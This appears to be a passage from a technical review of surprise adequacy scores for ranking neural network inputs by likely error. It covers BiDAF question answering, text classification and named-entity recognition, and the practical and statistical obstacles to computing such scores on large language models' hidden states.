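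Rare, serious faults are harder to measure than average accuracy. Suppose people check a random 500 of the 5,000 unsurprising images in the example and find no missed pedestrian. The other 4,500 could still contain quite a few. If 28 of the 5,000 images had a missed pedestrian, a sample of 500 would include none of them about 5% of the time. If only five did, the team would have to check about 2,250 images to be 95% sure of finding at least one, which is nearly half the labelling it saved by skipping these images.

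The team also has to repeat the check when the network changes, because retraining alters both the activation traces and the mistakes. A cut-off that left few faults among the skipped images for one version might leave many for the next. Kim and colleagues suggest a pilot study for each network to decide how many images to skip. They also expect engineers to accept different levels of error at different stages of development. Early on, a team looking for weaknesses can label the surprising images and ignore the rest at little risk. Before release, it needs an estimate that also covers the unsurprising images.

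Even a perfect estimate applies only to the images in the pool. A low fault rate on last summer's footage, for example, is weak evidence about winter driving, whichever images people labelled. *Operation is the hardest teacher* points out that test data may not represent the network's operating conditions, so it draws its samples from operational data instead. A carmaker would sample recent driving on the roads, and in the weather, for which it wants to claim safety.

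## Question answering: one score for a text of any length

A question-answering model computes one vector per word, so a tester has to reduce texts of different lengths to traces of equal length before computing surprise. In 2020, Kim and Yoo averaged the vectors of all the words in the passage and reported that surprise helps find wrong answers. In 2021, Kim and Yoo took the traces from the answer instead, tested four models, and found that surprise often fails.

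Both studies use version 1.1 of the Stanford dataset, in which every answer is a run of words from a Wikipedia paragraph. For a paragraph about precipitation in *SQuAD*, the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity", and the answer to a question about where droplets meet ice crystals is "within a cloud". This task is called extractive question answering because the model selects words from the passage instead of writing its own. The dataset has 87,599 training questions, which supply the reference set, and 10,570 test questions.

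### One vector for every word

The 2020 study tests a model called BiDAF, which Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues (2016), in *Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension*, designed for this task. BiDAF first computes a vector for each word in the passage and each word in the question, taking the neighbouring words into account. It then measures how similar each passage word is to each question word. From these similarities, it builds a longer vector for each passage word, with four parts:

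1. the passage word's own vector
2. a weighted mix of the question's word vectors, with the most weight on the words most similar to this passage word
3. the first two parts multiplied together, number by number
4. the passage word's vector multiplied by a summary of the passage words that best match the question

In the copy of BiDAF that Kim and Yoo used, each word has four parts of 800 numbers, or 3,200 in total. A 120-word passage therefore has 384,000 numbers, and a 200-word passage has 640,000. Cutting every passage to the same length would make the traces comparable, but as Kim and Yoo point out, it could cut off the answer.

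### Averaging the whole passage

In 2020, Kim and Yoo averaged the vectors of all the words in the passage so that the trace has 3,200 numbers whatever the length of the text. They accepted that averaging loses information, and chose it as the simplest way to find out whether surprise works on text at all.

Averaging over the whole passage greatly weakens the signal from a short answer. In a 120-word passage, a two-word answer makes up 1.7% of the average. Suppose one neuron's value varies independently from word to word with a standard deviation of 1, and both answer words are 6 units above the mean. They raise the passage's average by only 6 × 2/120, or 0.1. The averages of 120-word passages already vary with a standard deviation of about 0.09, so a deviation of 6 standard deviations in the answer shrinks to about 1.1 in the trace.

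Length can also affect the score directly. In the same example, the averages of 50-word passages have a standard deviation of 0.14, compared with 0.07 for 200-word passages. Short passages therefore tend to lie further from the mean of the reference set and look more surprising, even if nothing in them is unusual.

Seo and colleagues designed BiDAF to avoid this kind of loss. Earlier models often compressed the passage into one fixed-size vector, whereas BiDAF passes a separate vector for each word to the next layer. Averaging leaves the model's answers unchanged, but the surprise score loses much of the detail that the model uses to find them.

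Some information survives the averaging. When Kim and Yoo plotted the averaged traces of the test questions, the traces for questions starting with "when", "who", "how" and "where" formed separate clusters, while those for "what" questions were the most spread out. The second part of each word vector probably explains much of this. It is a weighted mix of the question's word vectors, and averaging it over the passage gives another weighted mix of the same vectors. The averaged trace may therefore contain a fair amount of information about the question but very little about the answer.

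### A small difference between right and wrong answers

Using LSA, the density-based score, Kim and Yoo found an average surprise of −158.4 for questions the model answered correctly and −152.8 for those it got wrong. As expected, surprise was higher for the wrong answers, and the difference had a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻³³.

The p-value is so small mainly because there are more than 10,000 test questions. The scores have a standard deviation of about 24 within each group, so the averages differ by only 0.24 standard deviations. If the scores in both groups follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen right one about 57% of the time. The same 57% can be calculated from the p-value without assuming a bell curve, because the p-value comes from a test that compares ranks. That test also treats the questions as independent, although the dataset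 averages nearly five questions per paragraph.

This ranking is too weak for the method Kim and colleagues proposed to reduce labelling for Hyundai, in which the tester accepts the least surprising predictions without checking them. The model gets 55% of the test questions wrong, and given the averages above, about 50% of the answers in the less surprising half would be wrong.

Kim and Yoo also tested a more modest use, labelling only the 100 most surprising questions. They compared the model's exact match (EM) on these with its average EM on 20 random samples of 100 questions. They did this for MDSA, for LSA on the whole vector, and for LSA on each of the vector's four parts. The table's second column is an estimate from the published averages, which again assumes bell curves.

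| Score | Chance that a wrong answer outranks a right one | EM, 100 most surprising | EM, random 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDSA, whole vector | 53% | 27.0 | 44.6 |
| LSA, whole vector | 57% | 31.0 | 45.35 |
| LSA, part 1 (passage word) | 52% | 44.0 | 44.35 |
| LSA, part 2 (question mix) | 58% | 30.0 | 45.95 |
| LSA, part 3 (passage × question) | 53% | 38.0 | 42.2 |
| LSA, part 4 (passage × summary) | 52% | 30.0 | 44.95 |

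With MDSA, a tester who labels 100 questions finds 73 wrong answers, compared with about 55 in a random sample. This useful gain of 18 is too large to be luck. The EM of 100 random questions has a standard error of about 5 points, so the MDSA selection's EM of 27.0 is about 3.6 standard errors below the model's overall EM of 44.97. Part 3's EM of 38.0 is only 1.4 standard errors below, which could easily be chance.

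The questions that part 1 ranks as most surprising are no harder than random ones, which contradicts Kim and Yoo's conclusion that all six variants can prioritise inputs effectively. This may be because BiDAF computes part 1 from the passage before combining the passage with the question, so all questions about the same passage have the same averaged trace and the same score. The 100 most surprising questions by this measure probably come from only about 20 passages. Part 2, which contains the question's word vectors, best separates right answers from wrong ones across the whole test set.

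The 100 questions that MDSA ranks highest have the lowest EM, but MDSA barely separates right from wrong answers overall. This would happen if a small group of questions had extreme MDSA scores and the model got most of them wrong. The published figures fit this explanation, because MDSA varies more among wrong answers than among right ones. MDSA would help a tester who can label 100 questions, but would add little for one who can label 5,000.

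(The published MDSA averages, 3,723 for right answers and 3,971 for wrong ones, appear to be squared distances. Over the reference set, the squared distance averages the number of values in the trace, here 3,200, so ordinary distances would be around 60. Leaving out the square root doesn't change the ranking.)

### Familiar questions that the model gets wrong

Even this small effect may come partly from the type of question. The averaged traces separate questions by their first word, and some types of answer are much easier to find than others. In *SQuAD*, a simple model had an F1 of 72.1% when the answer was a date and 31.2% when it was a verb phrase, while people scored 93.9% and 82.4%. If dates are familiar and verb phrases are rare, surprise will correlate with mistakes across the test set even if it is no higher for hard "when" questions than for easy ones. Kim and Yoo didn't measure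 the correlation within question types.

In a separate plot of the "when" questions, those the model answered correctly tended to cluster together, but the training traces covered almost the whole plot, including the areas with wrong answers. The "what" questions overlapped with the training traces in the same way. In these plots, then, most wrong answers come from inputs that resemble the training data, although a two-dimensional plot can hide differences that exist in 3,200 dimensions.

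Kim and Yoo suggest that the model's poor performance on its own training data may be responsible. It answers only 51.86% of the training questions correctly, so it gets nearly half the reference set wrong. A new question that resembles one of these wrongly answered questions is familiar, but that is no reason to trust the model's answer. Because the training data include the right answers, a tester could identify the questions the model gets wrong and leave them out of the reference set. The score would then measure similarity to questions the model can answer instead of similarity to all the training data.

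### Traces from the ends of the answer

In 2021, Kim and Yoo replaced the average with two vectors joined end to end, one for the first word of the answer and one for the last. The resulting trace has the same length for every question, and the rest of the passage no longer dilutes the answer. For new questions, the tester has to use the first and last words the model selected, because the right answer is unknown.

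This means the score can miss a different kind of error. Suppose the question asks when a treaty took effect, and the model selects the date on which it was signed. The trace comes from the words of a date chosen to answer a "when" question, and it may look just like the traces of thousands of correct dates in the reference set. Similarly, when a segmentation network labels a vehicle as road, the vehicle's features may look like those of road.

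Kim and Yoo also introduced two formulas for traces that form several clusters. They had found several clusters within a single class in models that label names in text, but not in image classifiers. A trace can lie in the middle of one such cluster and still be far from the mean of its class, so MDSA would give it a high surprise score. Traces in question answering have no classes, but clusters can serve as a substitute.

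The first formula, multimodal likelihood-based surprise (MLSA), describes the reference traces with a Gaussian mixture, which is a weighted sum of $k$ bell-shaped distributions:

$$\mathrm{MLSA}(x)=-\log\sum_{j=1}^{k}w_j\,N\big(a(x)\mid\mu_j,S_j\big)$$

$N$ is the density of a Gaussian distribution at the trace $a(x)$. Each Gaussian has its own mean $\mu_j$, covariance $S_j$ and weight $w_j$, and the weights add up to 1. LSA is a special case with one Gaussian for every reference trace, all with the same covariance and weight. The mixture uses far fewer Gaussians but fits the covariance of each one to the data.

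The second formula, multimodal Mahalanobis surprise (MMDSA), first sorts the reference traces into $k$ clusters. It then finds the cluster $c$ closest to the new trace and applies the MDSA formula within it:

$$\mathrm{MMDSA}(x)=\sqrt{\big(a(x)-\mu_c\big)^{\top}S_c^{-1}\big(a(x)-\mu_c\big)}$$

In the earlier example of two clusters around (−6, 0) and (6, 0), the new trace at (0, 0) has an MDSA of 0 but an MMDSA of 6. Its MLSA with two equally weighted Gaussians is 19.8, compared with 2.5 for a trace at the centre of either cluster.

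Kim and Yoo use the silhouette index to choose the number of clusters, $k$. For each trace, let $A$ be its average distance to the other traces in its own cluster and $B$ its average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. The index is $(B-A)/\max(A,B)$, so a trace with $A=2$ and $B=8$ scores 0.75. They try several values of $k$ and keep the one with the highest average index. Because clustering depends on a random start, they compute each score five times and average the results.

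### Failures and reversals

Kim and Yoo tested LSA, MDSA and the two new formulas on BiDAF, on two models developed from it, DocQA and QANet, and on FusionNet, which has a different design. For each formula, they ranked the test questions from least to most surprising and plotted EM and F1 as they added more questions, then repeated this in the opposite order. If the models do worse on more surprising questions, the curves should start high and fall in the first order, and start low and rise in the second.

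On DocQA, LSA partly reversed this pattern, so high-surprise questions could have a higher EM than low-surprise ones. A tester following the ranking would have done worse than one choosing at random. On BiDAF, choosing questions by MDSA made no difference to EM or F1. Two of the new formulas reduced these problems, MLSA on DocQA and MMDSA on BiDAF, but neither solved them across the models.

Kim and Yoo single out BiDAF, DocQA and QANet as especially difficult. Surprise seems to have worked better for FusionNet. Its plots have a vertical scale from 50 to 90, while those of the other models fit between roughly 60 or 70 and 80, so surprise probably separated its questions more clearly. The paper gives no correlations or significance tests for question answering, so it is hard to know how much better the result was. Kim and Yoo conclude that the task remains a challenge for surprise scores,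 whether or not the formula allows for clusters.

The EM and F1 columns in their table of model performance appear to be swapped. The table lists BiDAF with an EM of 77.18 and an F1 of 67.31, and the other three models also have a lower F1 than EM. F1 can't be lower than EM, because an exact match scores 100% on both, while any other answer scores 0 on EM and at least 0 on F1. Seo and colleagues report an EM of 67.7 and an F1 of 77.3 for BiDAF on the public development set, which is close to the table's figures once they are swapped.

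### Why the two studies disagree

MDSA was the best of the six variants at finding wrong answers from BiDAF in 2020, but it made no difference on BiDAF in 2021. The two experiments used the same dataset and models with the same name, but were otherwise mostly different.

| | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of BiDAF | A reimplementation with published weights | The original code and weights |
| EM | 44.97 | 67.31, after correcting the swap |
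| Activation trace | Average over all the words in the passage | First and last words of the answer |
| Result with MDSA | EM of 27.0 for the 100 most surprising questions, 44.6 for random ones | No difference between high and low surprise |

The new traces may be the cause. They describe the answer the model chose, while the averaged traces contain more about the question, and unusual questions may predict mistakes better than unusual answers do. The better model could also be the cause. A weak model fails on many unusual questions, but a stronger one may have learned to handle those, so that most of its remaining mistakes are on questions that look ordinary.

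The second explanation conflicts with Kim and Yoo's reasoning in 2020, when they blamed the poor separation between right and wrong answers on the model's low accuracy. By that reasoning, a more accurate BiDAF should have given better results, but it gave worse ones. To settle the question, someone would have to compute both kinds of trace on both copies of the model, which takes no new labels because the test questions already have reference answers.

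### Text classification and named entities

The 2021 study also covers two tasks in which the output has classes. The first is text classification, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or negative. The model must combine the whole text into one internal representation before choosing a class, so the trace has a fixed length and the tester doesn't need to average anything.

Surprise worked on these texts much as it does on images. Accuracy fell steadily as more surprising texts entered the test set, both for news articles and for long film reviews, where one of the models classified about 94% of the texts correctly. The older formulas worked well enough that MLSA and MMDSA were unnecessary. Entropy also worked well.

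The exception was a set of short phrases from film reviews, labelled with five levels of sentiment. The model classified only 44.6% of them correctly, and both surprise and entropy did worse there than two scores based on Monte Carlo dropout. Kim and Yoo suspect that the model was badly trained, which would make its training traces a poor reference.

Weiss and Tonella ran a stricter test on the film reviews, with 100 separately trained models. The table uses the same measure as their image tests. A random order scores about 50% on this measure, and a perfect ranking would score about 92% on the ordinary reviews, because the models misclassify 16% of them. The altered reviews contain typing errors, wrong automatic corrections and badly chosen synonyms. All the surprise scores are calculated within the predicted class.

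| Score | Ordinary reviews | With altered reviews added |
|---|---|---|
| Class probability | 73.5% | 68.9% |
| DSA | 66.2% | 65.2% |
| MDSA | 65.8% | 64.1% |
| MMDSA | 60.4% | 60.8% |
| MLSA | 56.0% | 57.6% |
| LSA | 55.8% | 56.1% |

Class probability here is one minus the probability of the predicted class. DeepGini and entropy give the same results because, with only two classes, all three scores rank the reviews in the same order. Class probability beats every form of surprise on text, as it did on images. Dividing each class into clusters doesn't help much, since MLSA is barely better than LSA and MMDSA is worse than MDSA. This fits Kim and Yoo's finding that text classifiers don't need the new formulas.

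Surprise performed slightly better in one of Weiss and Tonella's experiments, which used the scores to choose reviews for retraining. On the altered reviews, DSA raised accuracy by 0.48 percentage points more than random selection did, MDSA by 0.47 and DeepGini by 0.37. They call this a clear win for surprise on this dataset, but when they analyzed all the retraining experiments together, DSA did not differ significantly from the simple uncertainty scores. A lead of 0.1 points would also matter little to a team deciding what to label.

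The second task is named-entity recognition, in which the model marks words as the name of a person, a place, an organisation or something else. Kim and Yoo treat it as a series of small classifications. They record a trace for each entity and compare it with traces from the same class. This avoids the problem of length, but people label whole sentences, so a tester who ranks sentences still needs a rule for aggregating the scores, as in segmentation.

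The older formulas gave mixed results on this task. For some models and classes, LSA or MDSA failed to separate easy entities from hard ones, and in two of the published plots LSA ranked them in reverse order. MLSA often corrected these failures, which supports the idea that clusters within a class caused them. DSA, which compares individual traces and makes no assumption about the shape of a class, was reliable throughout, as was one of the dropout scores, but both take more computation.

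### The model's own confidence in its answer

Kim and Yoo compare surprise with uncertainty scores for text classification and named entities, but not for question answering, where they state that no such score is available. Yet BiDAF computes one every time it answers. For each word in the passage, it calculates the probability that the answer starts there and the probability that it ends there. It then selects the span with the highest product:

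$$P(k,l)=p^{\text{start}}_k\,p^{\text{end}}_l,\qquad k\le l$$

If the most likely first word has a probability of 0.8 and the most likely last word 0.7, the span has a probability of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. A tester could label the questions with the lowest span probabilities first. DeepGini would work too, because choosing the first word is a classification with one class per word in the passage.

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, show how well the span probability works. They wanted a model to decline questions it would probably get wrong, which requires the same ranking as test selection. They trained BERT, a newer language model, on version 1.1 of the Stanford dataset, then tested it on an equal mixture of Stanford questions and questions from one of five other datasets, which include news articles and trivia. BERT matched a reference answer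 on 81% of the Stanford questions but only 18% to 48% of the others.

Their results for the Stanford questions allow a rough comparison with surprise. At one confidence threshold, the model answered about 59% of the questions and got 92% of them right. It would have got about 64% of the declined questions right, so those included roughly three quarters of all its wrong answers. If the confidence values follow bell curves, a wrong answer has lower confidence than a right one about 80% of the time. The figure for LSA in the 2020 study was 57%. The models are very different, so the span probability might not beat surprise by the same margin on BiDAF. But the gap is wide enough to make the span probability the better starting point for a tester with no other evidence.

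The mixture is a harder test because the model is too confident on unfamiliar questions. When the span probability was 0.6, about 80% of the model's answers to Stanford questions were right, but only 45% of its answers to the others were. Kamath and colleagues therefore compared several ways to decide which questions to answer. The table gives the share of questions in the mixture that the model could answer while keeping 80% of its answers right.

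| How the model decides | Share of questions answered |
|---|---|
| Variation in the span probability over 30 dropout runs | 24.5% |
| Outlier detector | 37.9% |
| Span probability | 48.2% |
| Calibrator | 56.1% |
| Average span probability over 30 dropout runs | 57.5% |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9% |

The calibrator is a small second model that predicts whether an answer is right. It uses the lengths of the passage and the answer, and the five highest probabilities. Kamath and colleagues trained it on 1,600 Stanford questions and 1,600 from another of the five datasets, which was not the one they tested on.

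The outlier detector is the most relevant to surprise. It has the same design and inputs as the calibrator, but it was trained to recognise questions that don't come from the Stanford dataset. It did clearly worse than the plain span probability, even though half the test questions were unfamiliar and the model made far more mistakes on them. Most of the unfamiliar datasets contained many questions that the model could answer, and a detector of unfamiliar questions rejects those too. The experiment tests the assumption behind surprise, that unfamiliar inputs are the ones the model gets wrong, and on this task that assumption was a poor guide to the model's mistakes. It doesn't test surprise directly, because the detector didn't use activation traces.

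Passage length was one of the calibrator's more useful inputs. Without it, the share of questions answered fell from 56.1% to 51.7%. Kamath and colleagues suggest that longer passages contain more candidate answers, and that length differs between datasets. Averaging tends to make short passages look more surprising, which is a further problem for the averaged traces of 2020 if longer passages are harder.

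### Where the model's confidence fails

Span probability also has weaknesses. Clark and Gardner (2017) introduced DocQA in *Simple and Effective Multi-Paragraph Reading Comprehension*. They applied a model to several paragraphs and kept the answer with the highest raw score, which is the score before conversion to a probability. Raw scores can be misleading because ordinary training doesn't make them comparable across paragraphs. Adding 10 to every score in one paragraph, for example, leaves the probabilities within it unchanged.

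Clark and Gardner also found that the model favoured phrases of the type the question called for, whether or not they answered it. Asked how many tree species are in the rainforest, it assigned higher confidence to "1,160,000", an area in square miles from one paragraph, than to the correct "1,100" from another. They suggest this happens because the model trained only on paragraphs that contained an answer, where picking the only number often works. To correct this, they also trained it on paragraphs without an answer and calculated the probabilities across all the paragraphs from one document.

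This weakness matters less on the Stanford test set, where every passage contains the answer. A deployed system may receive passages that don't, and then a high span probability could mean only that one phrase looks more like an answer than the rest. Surprise might not reveal the mistake either. If the trace comes from the ends of the selected phrase, a wrong number chosen in reply to a "how many" question may still get a low surprise score.

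Also, some of the apparent mistakes are acceptable answers. For each of two pairs of datasets, Kamath and colleagues inspected 100 answers that were marked wrong even though the calibrator had been confident in them. In one pair, 62% were valid alternatives or slightly different spans that should have counted as correct, and in the other, 34% were. Ranking these answers as safe is correct, but exact match counts it as an error. Kim and Yoo's evaluation has the same problem, so their results may somewhat understate how well surprise finds answers that a reader would reject.

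A tester could use the calibrator to find out whether surprise adds anything to the model's confidence. The calibrator's most important inputs are five probabilities. When Kamath and colleagues removed them, the share of questions answered fell from 56.1% to 24.6%. The tester could add MDSA or MLSA to the full list of inputs and measure whether the share rises above 56.1%. The mixture of familiar and unfamiliar questions would be a fair test, because the span probability is too high there and a measure of unfamiliarity has the most to correct.

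## Language models: what a surprise score would need

BiDAF and similar models select their answers from a passage, whereas a large language model generates its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, every layer of the model computes a hidden state, a vector that can serve as an activation trace, so a tester can still apply the formulas for LSA and MDSA. The problems concern the inputs to the formulas and how to check the resulting scores. Some arise from limited access to the model, and a tester inside the company that built it would not face them. Others are engineering problems, which take computing power and care to solve. The rest are problems of principle that neither access nor engineering would solve.

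### The reference set

For an image classifier, the reference set is the training data. A language model does most of its learning in pre-training, by predicting the next token in an enormous collection of text. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute AI2, was trained on 4 trillion tokens. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 15.5 trillion for a larger model. At 4,096 numbers per token and two bytes per number, storing the hidden states from a single layer of OLMo 2 for all 4 trillion tokens would take about 33 petabytes.

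MDSA doesn't require storing every training activation. It needs only a mean and a covariance, which software can update as it processes the data. For common kinds of text, a random sample far smaller than the tenth used for image classifiers would probably be enough, but such a sample can miss rare subjects. If one document in ten million covers a subject, a random sample of a million documents misses it about 90% of the time, although a corpus of three billion documents contains about 300 on it. The model may have learned the subject well even though inputs about it get high surprise scores. Corpus size is therefore an engineering problem that better sampling can reduce.

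Access is a bigger problem, because developers often keep their training data secret. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) rates AI developers out of 100 on what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. The project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, shows low scores on data in 2023 and 2024 too. Open weights don't solve this, because a developer can publish a model's parameters and keep its training text private. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) does not count the research agent DR Tulu as fully open because, although DR Tulu's developers published their own training data and code, they started from an open-weight model whose pre-training data are not fully available.

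A few developers publish their data. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists the sources of the 100 billion tokens in the model's second training stage. But published data can still be awkward to use. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) relies on an existing public index of the pre-training text because the corpus is so large. That index covers Dolma 1.7, a collection that supplied five of the seven parts of OLMo 2's pre-training mix but not the web pages in it. A tester who used Dolma 1.7 as the reference set would therefore leave out the web pages that OLMo 2 learned from.

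A tester without the pre-training data has to use a smaller reference set, and what counts as surprising depends on which set they choose. If it is the fine-tuning data, the examples used to adapt the model after pre-training, an input is surprising when it differs from the tasks in those examples, even if pre-training covered it thoroughly. If it is a sample of users' prompts, an input is surprising when it differs from normal use, so a hard question that users ask every day counts as familiar. A set of questions the model answered correctly comes closest to what the tester wants, but someone has to judge the answers first. If the tester also has a set of questions the model got wrong, training a classifier to tell the two sets apart may be a better use of the labels than measuring distance from one of them.

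Even OLMo's developers, who have all the training data, would have to decide which stage of training defines what is familiar.

Using two reference sets can make the meaning of a surprise score more precise. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2024) describes the relative Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the task's own data minus the distance from a large general collection of text. Suppose a medical question full of typing errors lies 90 units from a set of medical questions and 85 from general text, while a question about tenancy law lies 80 from the medical set and 40 from general text. The misspelt question is more surprising by plain distance. But the relative distance is 5 for the misspelt question and 40 for the legal one, so the legal question, which is outside the task, ranks first.

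### Access to hidden states

Developers can record any hidden state in their own models, but customers of the main commercial models can't, because the ordinary interfaces return only the model's output. For example, Anthropic's *Messages*, the reference page for its Claude models, describes a reply as a list of blocks, such as text, thinking and tool calls.

Even the probabilities of the output tokens, which a tester would need for a score like DeepGini, have become harder to get. In late 2026, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for these probabilities unless they switch off the model's reasoning, which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't allow. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, a guide to using Claude through OpenAI's software, lists the setting that requests them as ignored. On Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest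 Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* why these models had stopped returning probabilities, and an unattributed reply described the change as intended. A customer of these models can therefore compute neither surprise nor the simplest alternatives to it. The tester can still use the output text, for example by asking the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree.

A tester can run an open-weight model and save its hidden states. vLLM, a popular program for running such models, has a function that saves them. For a model with 4,096 numbers per state, Schmitt-Ulms calculates in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM* that the hidden states of 8,000 tokens at four layers take up 268 megabytes. The function saves states only for the prompt, so to score an answer, the tester can let the model write it and then submit the prompt and the answer together as a new prompt. Agnimo,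 Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, recovered token probabilities in a similar way for answers that an earlier project had collected.

Small differences in software can spoil the comparison with the reference set. vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction* notes that the last layer's states are saved before the model's final normalisation step, so a tester shouldn't compare them with states from a program that applies it. Ko and Chen (2026), in *vLLM.hook*, still describe the support for extracting model internals as limited. Large models are also harder to run. Kimi (2026) promised the full weights of its Kimi K3 model by 27 July 2026, but its 2.8 trillion parameters alone need about 1.4 terabytes of memory at four bits each. These are engineering problems for users of open weights, while customers of closed models have no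 access to the internals at all.

### Which layer and which token

A tester who can read the hidden states has far too many numbers to work with. The *Kimi K3* model card lists 93 layers and hidden states of 7,168 numbers, or 666,624 numbers per token.

Researchers don't agree on the best layer. Earlier work on models that turn one text into another, as in translation, used the last layer. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025) cites newer research suggesting that middle layers may be better for decoder-only models, the design behind most current chat systems. One possible reason is that the model computes the next token's probabilities directly from the last hidden state, so that state may add little information beyond them.

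*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) always uses the layer 70% of the way through the model, which would be layer 65 in Kimi K3. A rule fixed in advance may miss the best layer, but it avoids choosing one that did well by luck. Someone who tries all 93 layers on the same few hundred labelled questions and keeps the best result will probably overestimate how well the score works.

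What the score can detect depends on which tokens it uses. The trace from the last prompt token comes before the model has written anything, so it can't reveal a mistake in the answer. Averaging over the answer covers every token but dilutes a short mistake, much as averaging over a passage did for BiDAF. Li and colleagues used the tokens that contain the answer itself, which are the chosen letter in multiple-choice questions and the identifier in computer security questions. In a long free-form answer, the tester doesn't know in advance which tokens contain the mistake, so they face the same aggregation problem as in segmentation.

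A single hidden state may also contain information about several kinds of uncertainty. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) looks separately for the model's uncertainty about the next token, the improbability of the current token and the improbability of the one before. It also considers the difference

$$S_t-H_t,\qquad S_t=-\log P_t(\text{token}_t)$$

where $P_t$ gives the model's probabilities for token $t$ and $H_t$ is their entropy, the average value of $S_t$ that the model would expect. Suppose a story needs a name for its hero, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 names. Any name then has an $S_t$ of 6.9, but $H_t$ is also 6.9, so the difference is zero. If the model instead gives one word a probability of 0.999 and the text continues with another that has 0.001, $S_t$ is again 6.9 but $H_t$ is almost zero. Only the second case is a warning. A trace that mainly reflected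 $S_t$ would make both look equally unusual.

Each hidden state also depends on all the text before it. A thousand answers of 200 tokens each therefore give 200,000 hidden states but only 1,000 independent examples. The same dependence can hide a mistake. If the model gets the year of a treaty wrong, it may write the rest of the paragraph to fit that year, and the later tokens will look ordinary given the earlier ones.

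Who wrote the text may also affect the score. *From Simulation to Enaction* reports that models trained further after pre-training can recognise their own generated text. If people wrote the reference answers, part of a new answer's distance from them may only reflect that the model wrote it. The tester can avoid this by having the model generate the reference answers as well. Experiments on labelled questions can settle these engineering choices for one model and one task, but the results may not apply to others.

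### Too many neurons for the data

MDSA needs the inverse of a covariance matrix. For hidden states of $d$ numbers, the matrix has $d(d+1)/2$ separate entries, one variance for each neuron and one covariance for each pair. With 4,096 neurons, that is 8,390,656. A sample of $n$ traces can vary around its mean in at most $n-1$ directions, so with 4,096 traces or fewer, the estimated variance is zero in at least one direction and the matrix has no inverse. Agnimo and colleagues set aside 1,000 examples per task for fitting such scores. If each example supplies one trace of 4,096 numbers, the estimated variance is zero in at least 3,097 directions.

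An example with two neurons shows what goes wrong. Suppose the only reference traces are (1, 1) and (3, 3). Their mean is (2, 2), and all their variation lies along the diagonal:

$$S=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix}$$

A new trace at (3, 1) deviates at right angles to the diagonal. The estimated variance in that direction is zero, so computing the trace's score would mean dividing by zero.

Shrinkage solves this by mixing $S$ with a simpler matrix in which every neuron has the same variance and no two neurons vary together:

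$$S_\lambda=(1-\lambda)\,S+\lambda\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}(S)}{d}\,I$$

Here $\operatorname{tr}(S)$ is the sum of the variances, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the simpler matrix. The table shows the MDSA of two new traces at the same straight-line distance from the mean.

| $\lambda$ | Trace (3, 3) | Trace (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No inverse | No inverse |
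| 0.1 | 0.73 | 3.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With a small $\lambda$, the trace off the diagonal is far more surprising. As $\lambda$ grows, the score loses information about how neurons vary together, until it is just rescaled straight-line distance.

The other common remedy is principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the directions in which the reference traces vary most. With 100 directions, the covariance matrix has 5,050 distinct entries, and 1,000 traces are enough to invert it. But PCA discards the directions in which the reference traces hardly vary, and a deviation there may be the clearest sign of something new. In the example, keeping only the diagonal direction gives (3, 1) a score of 0 and (3, 3) a score of 0.71, whereas light shrinkage gives (3, 1) the higher score.

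*TrajGuard* (2026), a method for detecting attempts to get around a chat model's safeguards, uses both PCA and shrinkage. *Fine-grained Uncertainty Modeling in Neural Networks* (2020) keeps only the variances, partly because the time to invert a full matrix grows with the cube of its width. Inverting the matrix for 4,096 neurons takes roughly 69 billion steps, which a modern processor can finish in seconds, so a shortage of data is now the more serious limit.

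Having slightly more traces than neurons isn't enough either. Suppose all 4,096 neurons vary independently with a true variance of 1, and the tester has 5,000 traces. Random matrix theory predicts that the estimated variances will range from about 0.01 in some directions to 3.6 in others. MDSA would then magnify deviations in some directions about tenfold by chance. With 100,000 independent traces, the range narrows to between 0.64 and 1.45. Reference text needs no labels, so a tester running an open-weight model can usually collect that many traces. This obstacle, too, is an engineering problem, unless the tester wants a reference set of answers that people have checked.

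### A few enormous values

Some neurons in a language model take values thousands of times larger than the rest. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found two such neurons in LLaMA2-7B, an older open-weight model. These neurons take their large values at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. In one example, the largest value was 2,622 and the median size was 0.2. Setting four of these large values to zero ruined the model's performance, but setting them to their average values made almost no difference.

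Newer work finds the same pattern. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) call massive activations pervasive and find that a single channel, at a fixed position in each model, controls whether they appear. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) shows that in Qwen3-4B, the hidden state of a token with massive activations points in nearly the same direction whatever the input.

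These values carry little information about the input, but they vary enough to dominate a distance. In LLaMA2-7B, the two largest have standard deviations of 141 and 83 across texts. If the other 4,094 neurons each have a standard deviation of 0.5, these two account for 96% of the total variance. The straight-line distances in DSA would then depend almost entirely on these two, and PCA set to keep 95% of the variance would discard all the other neurons. The two also distort shrinkage by raising the average variance from 0.25 to 6.8. A $\lambda$ of 0.1 then raises the estimated variance of an ordinary neuron from 0.25 to 0.90, so a deviation of three standard deviations counts as only 1.6.

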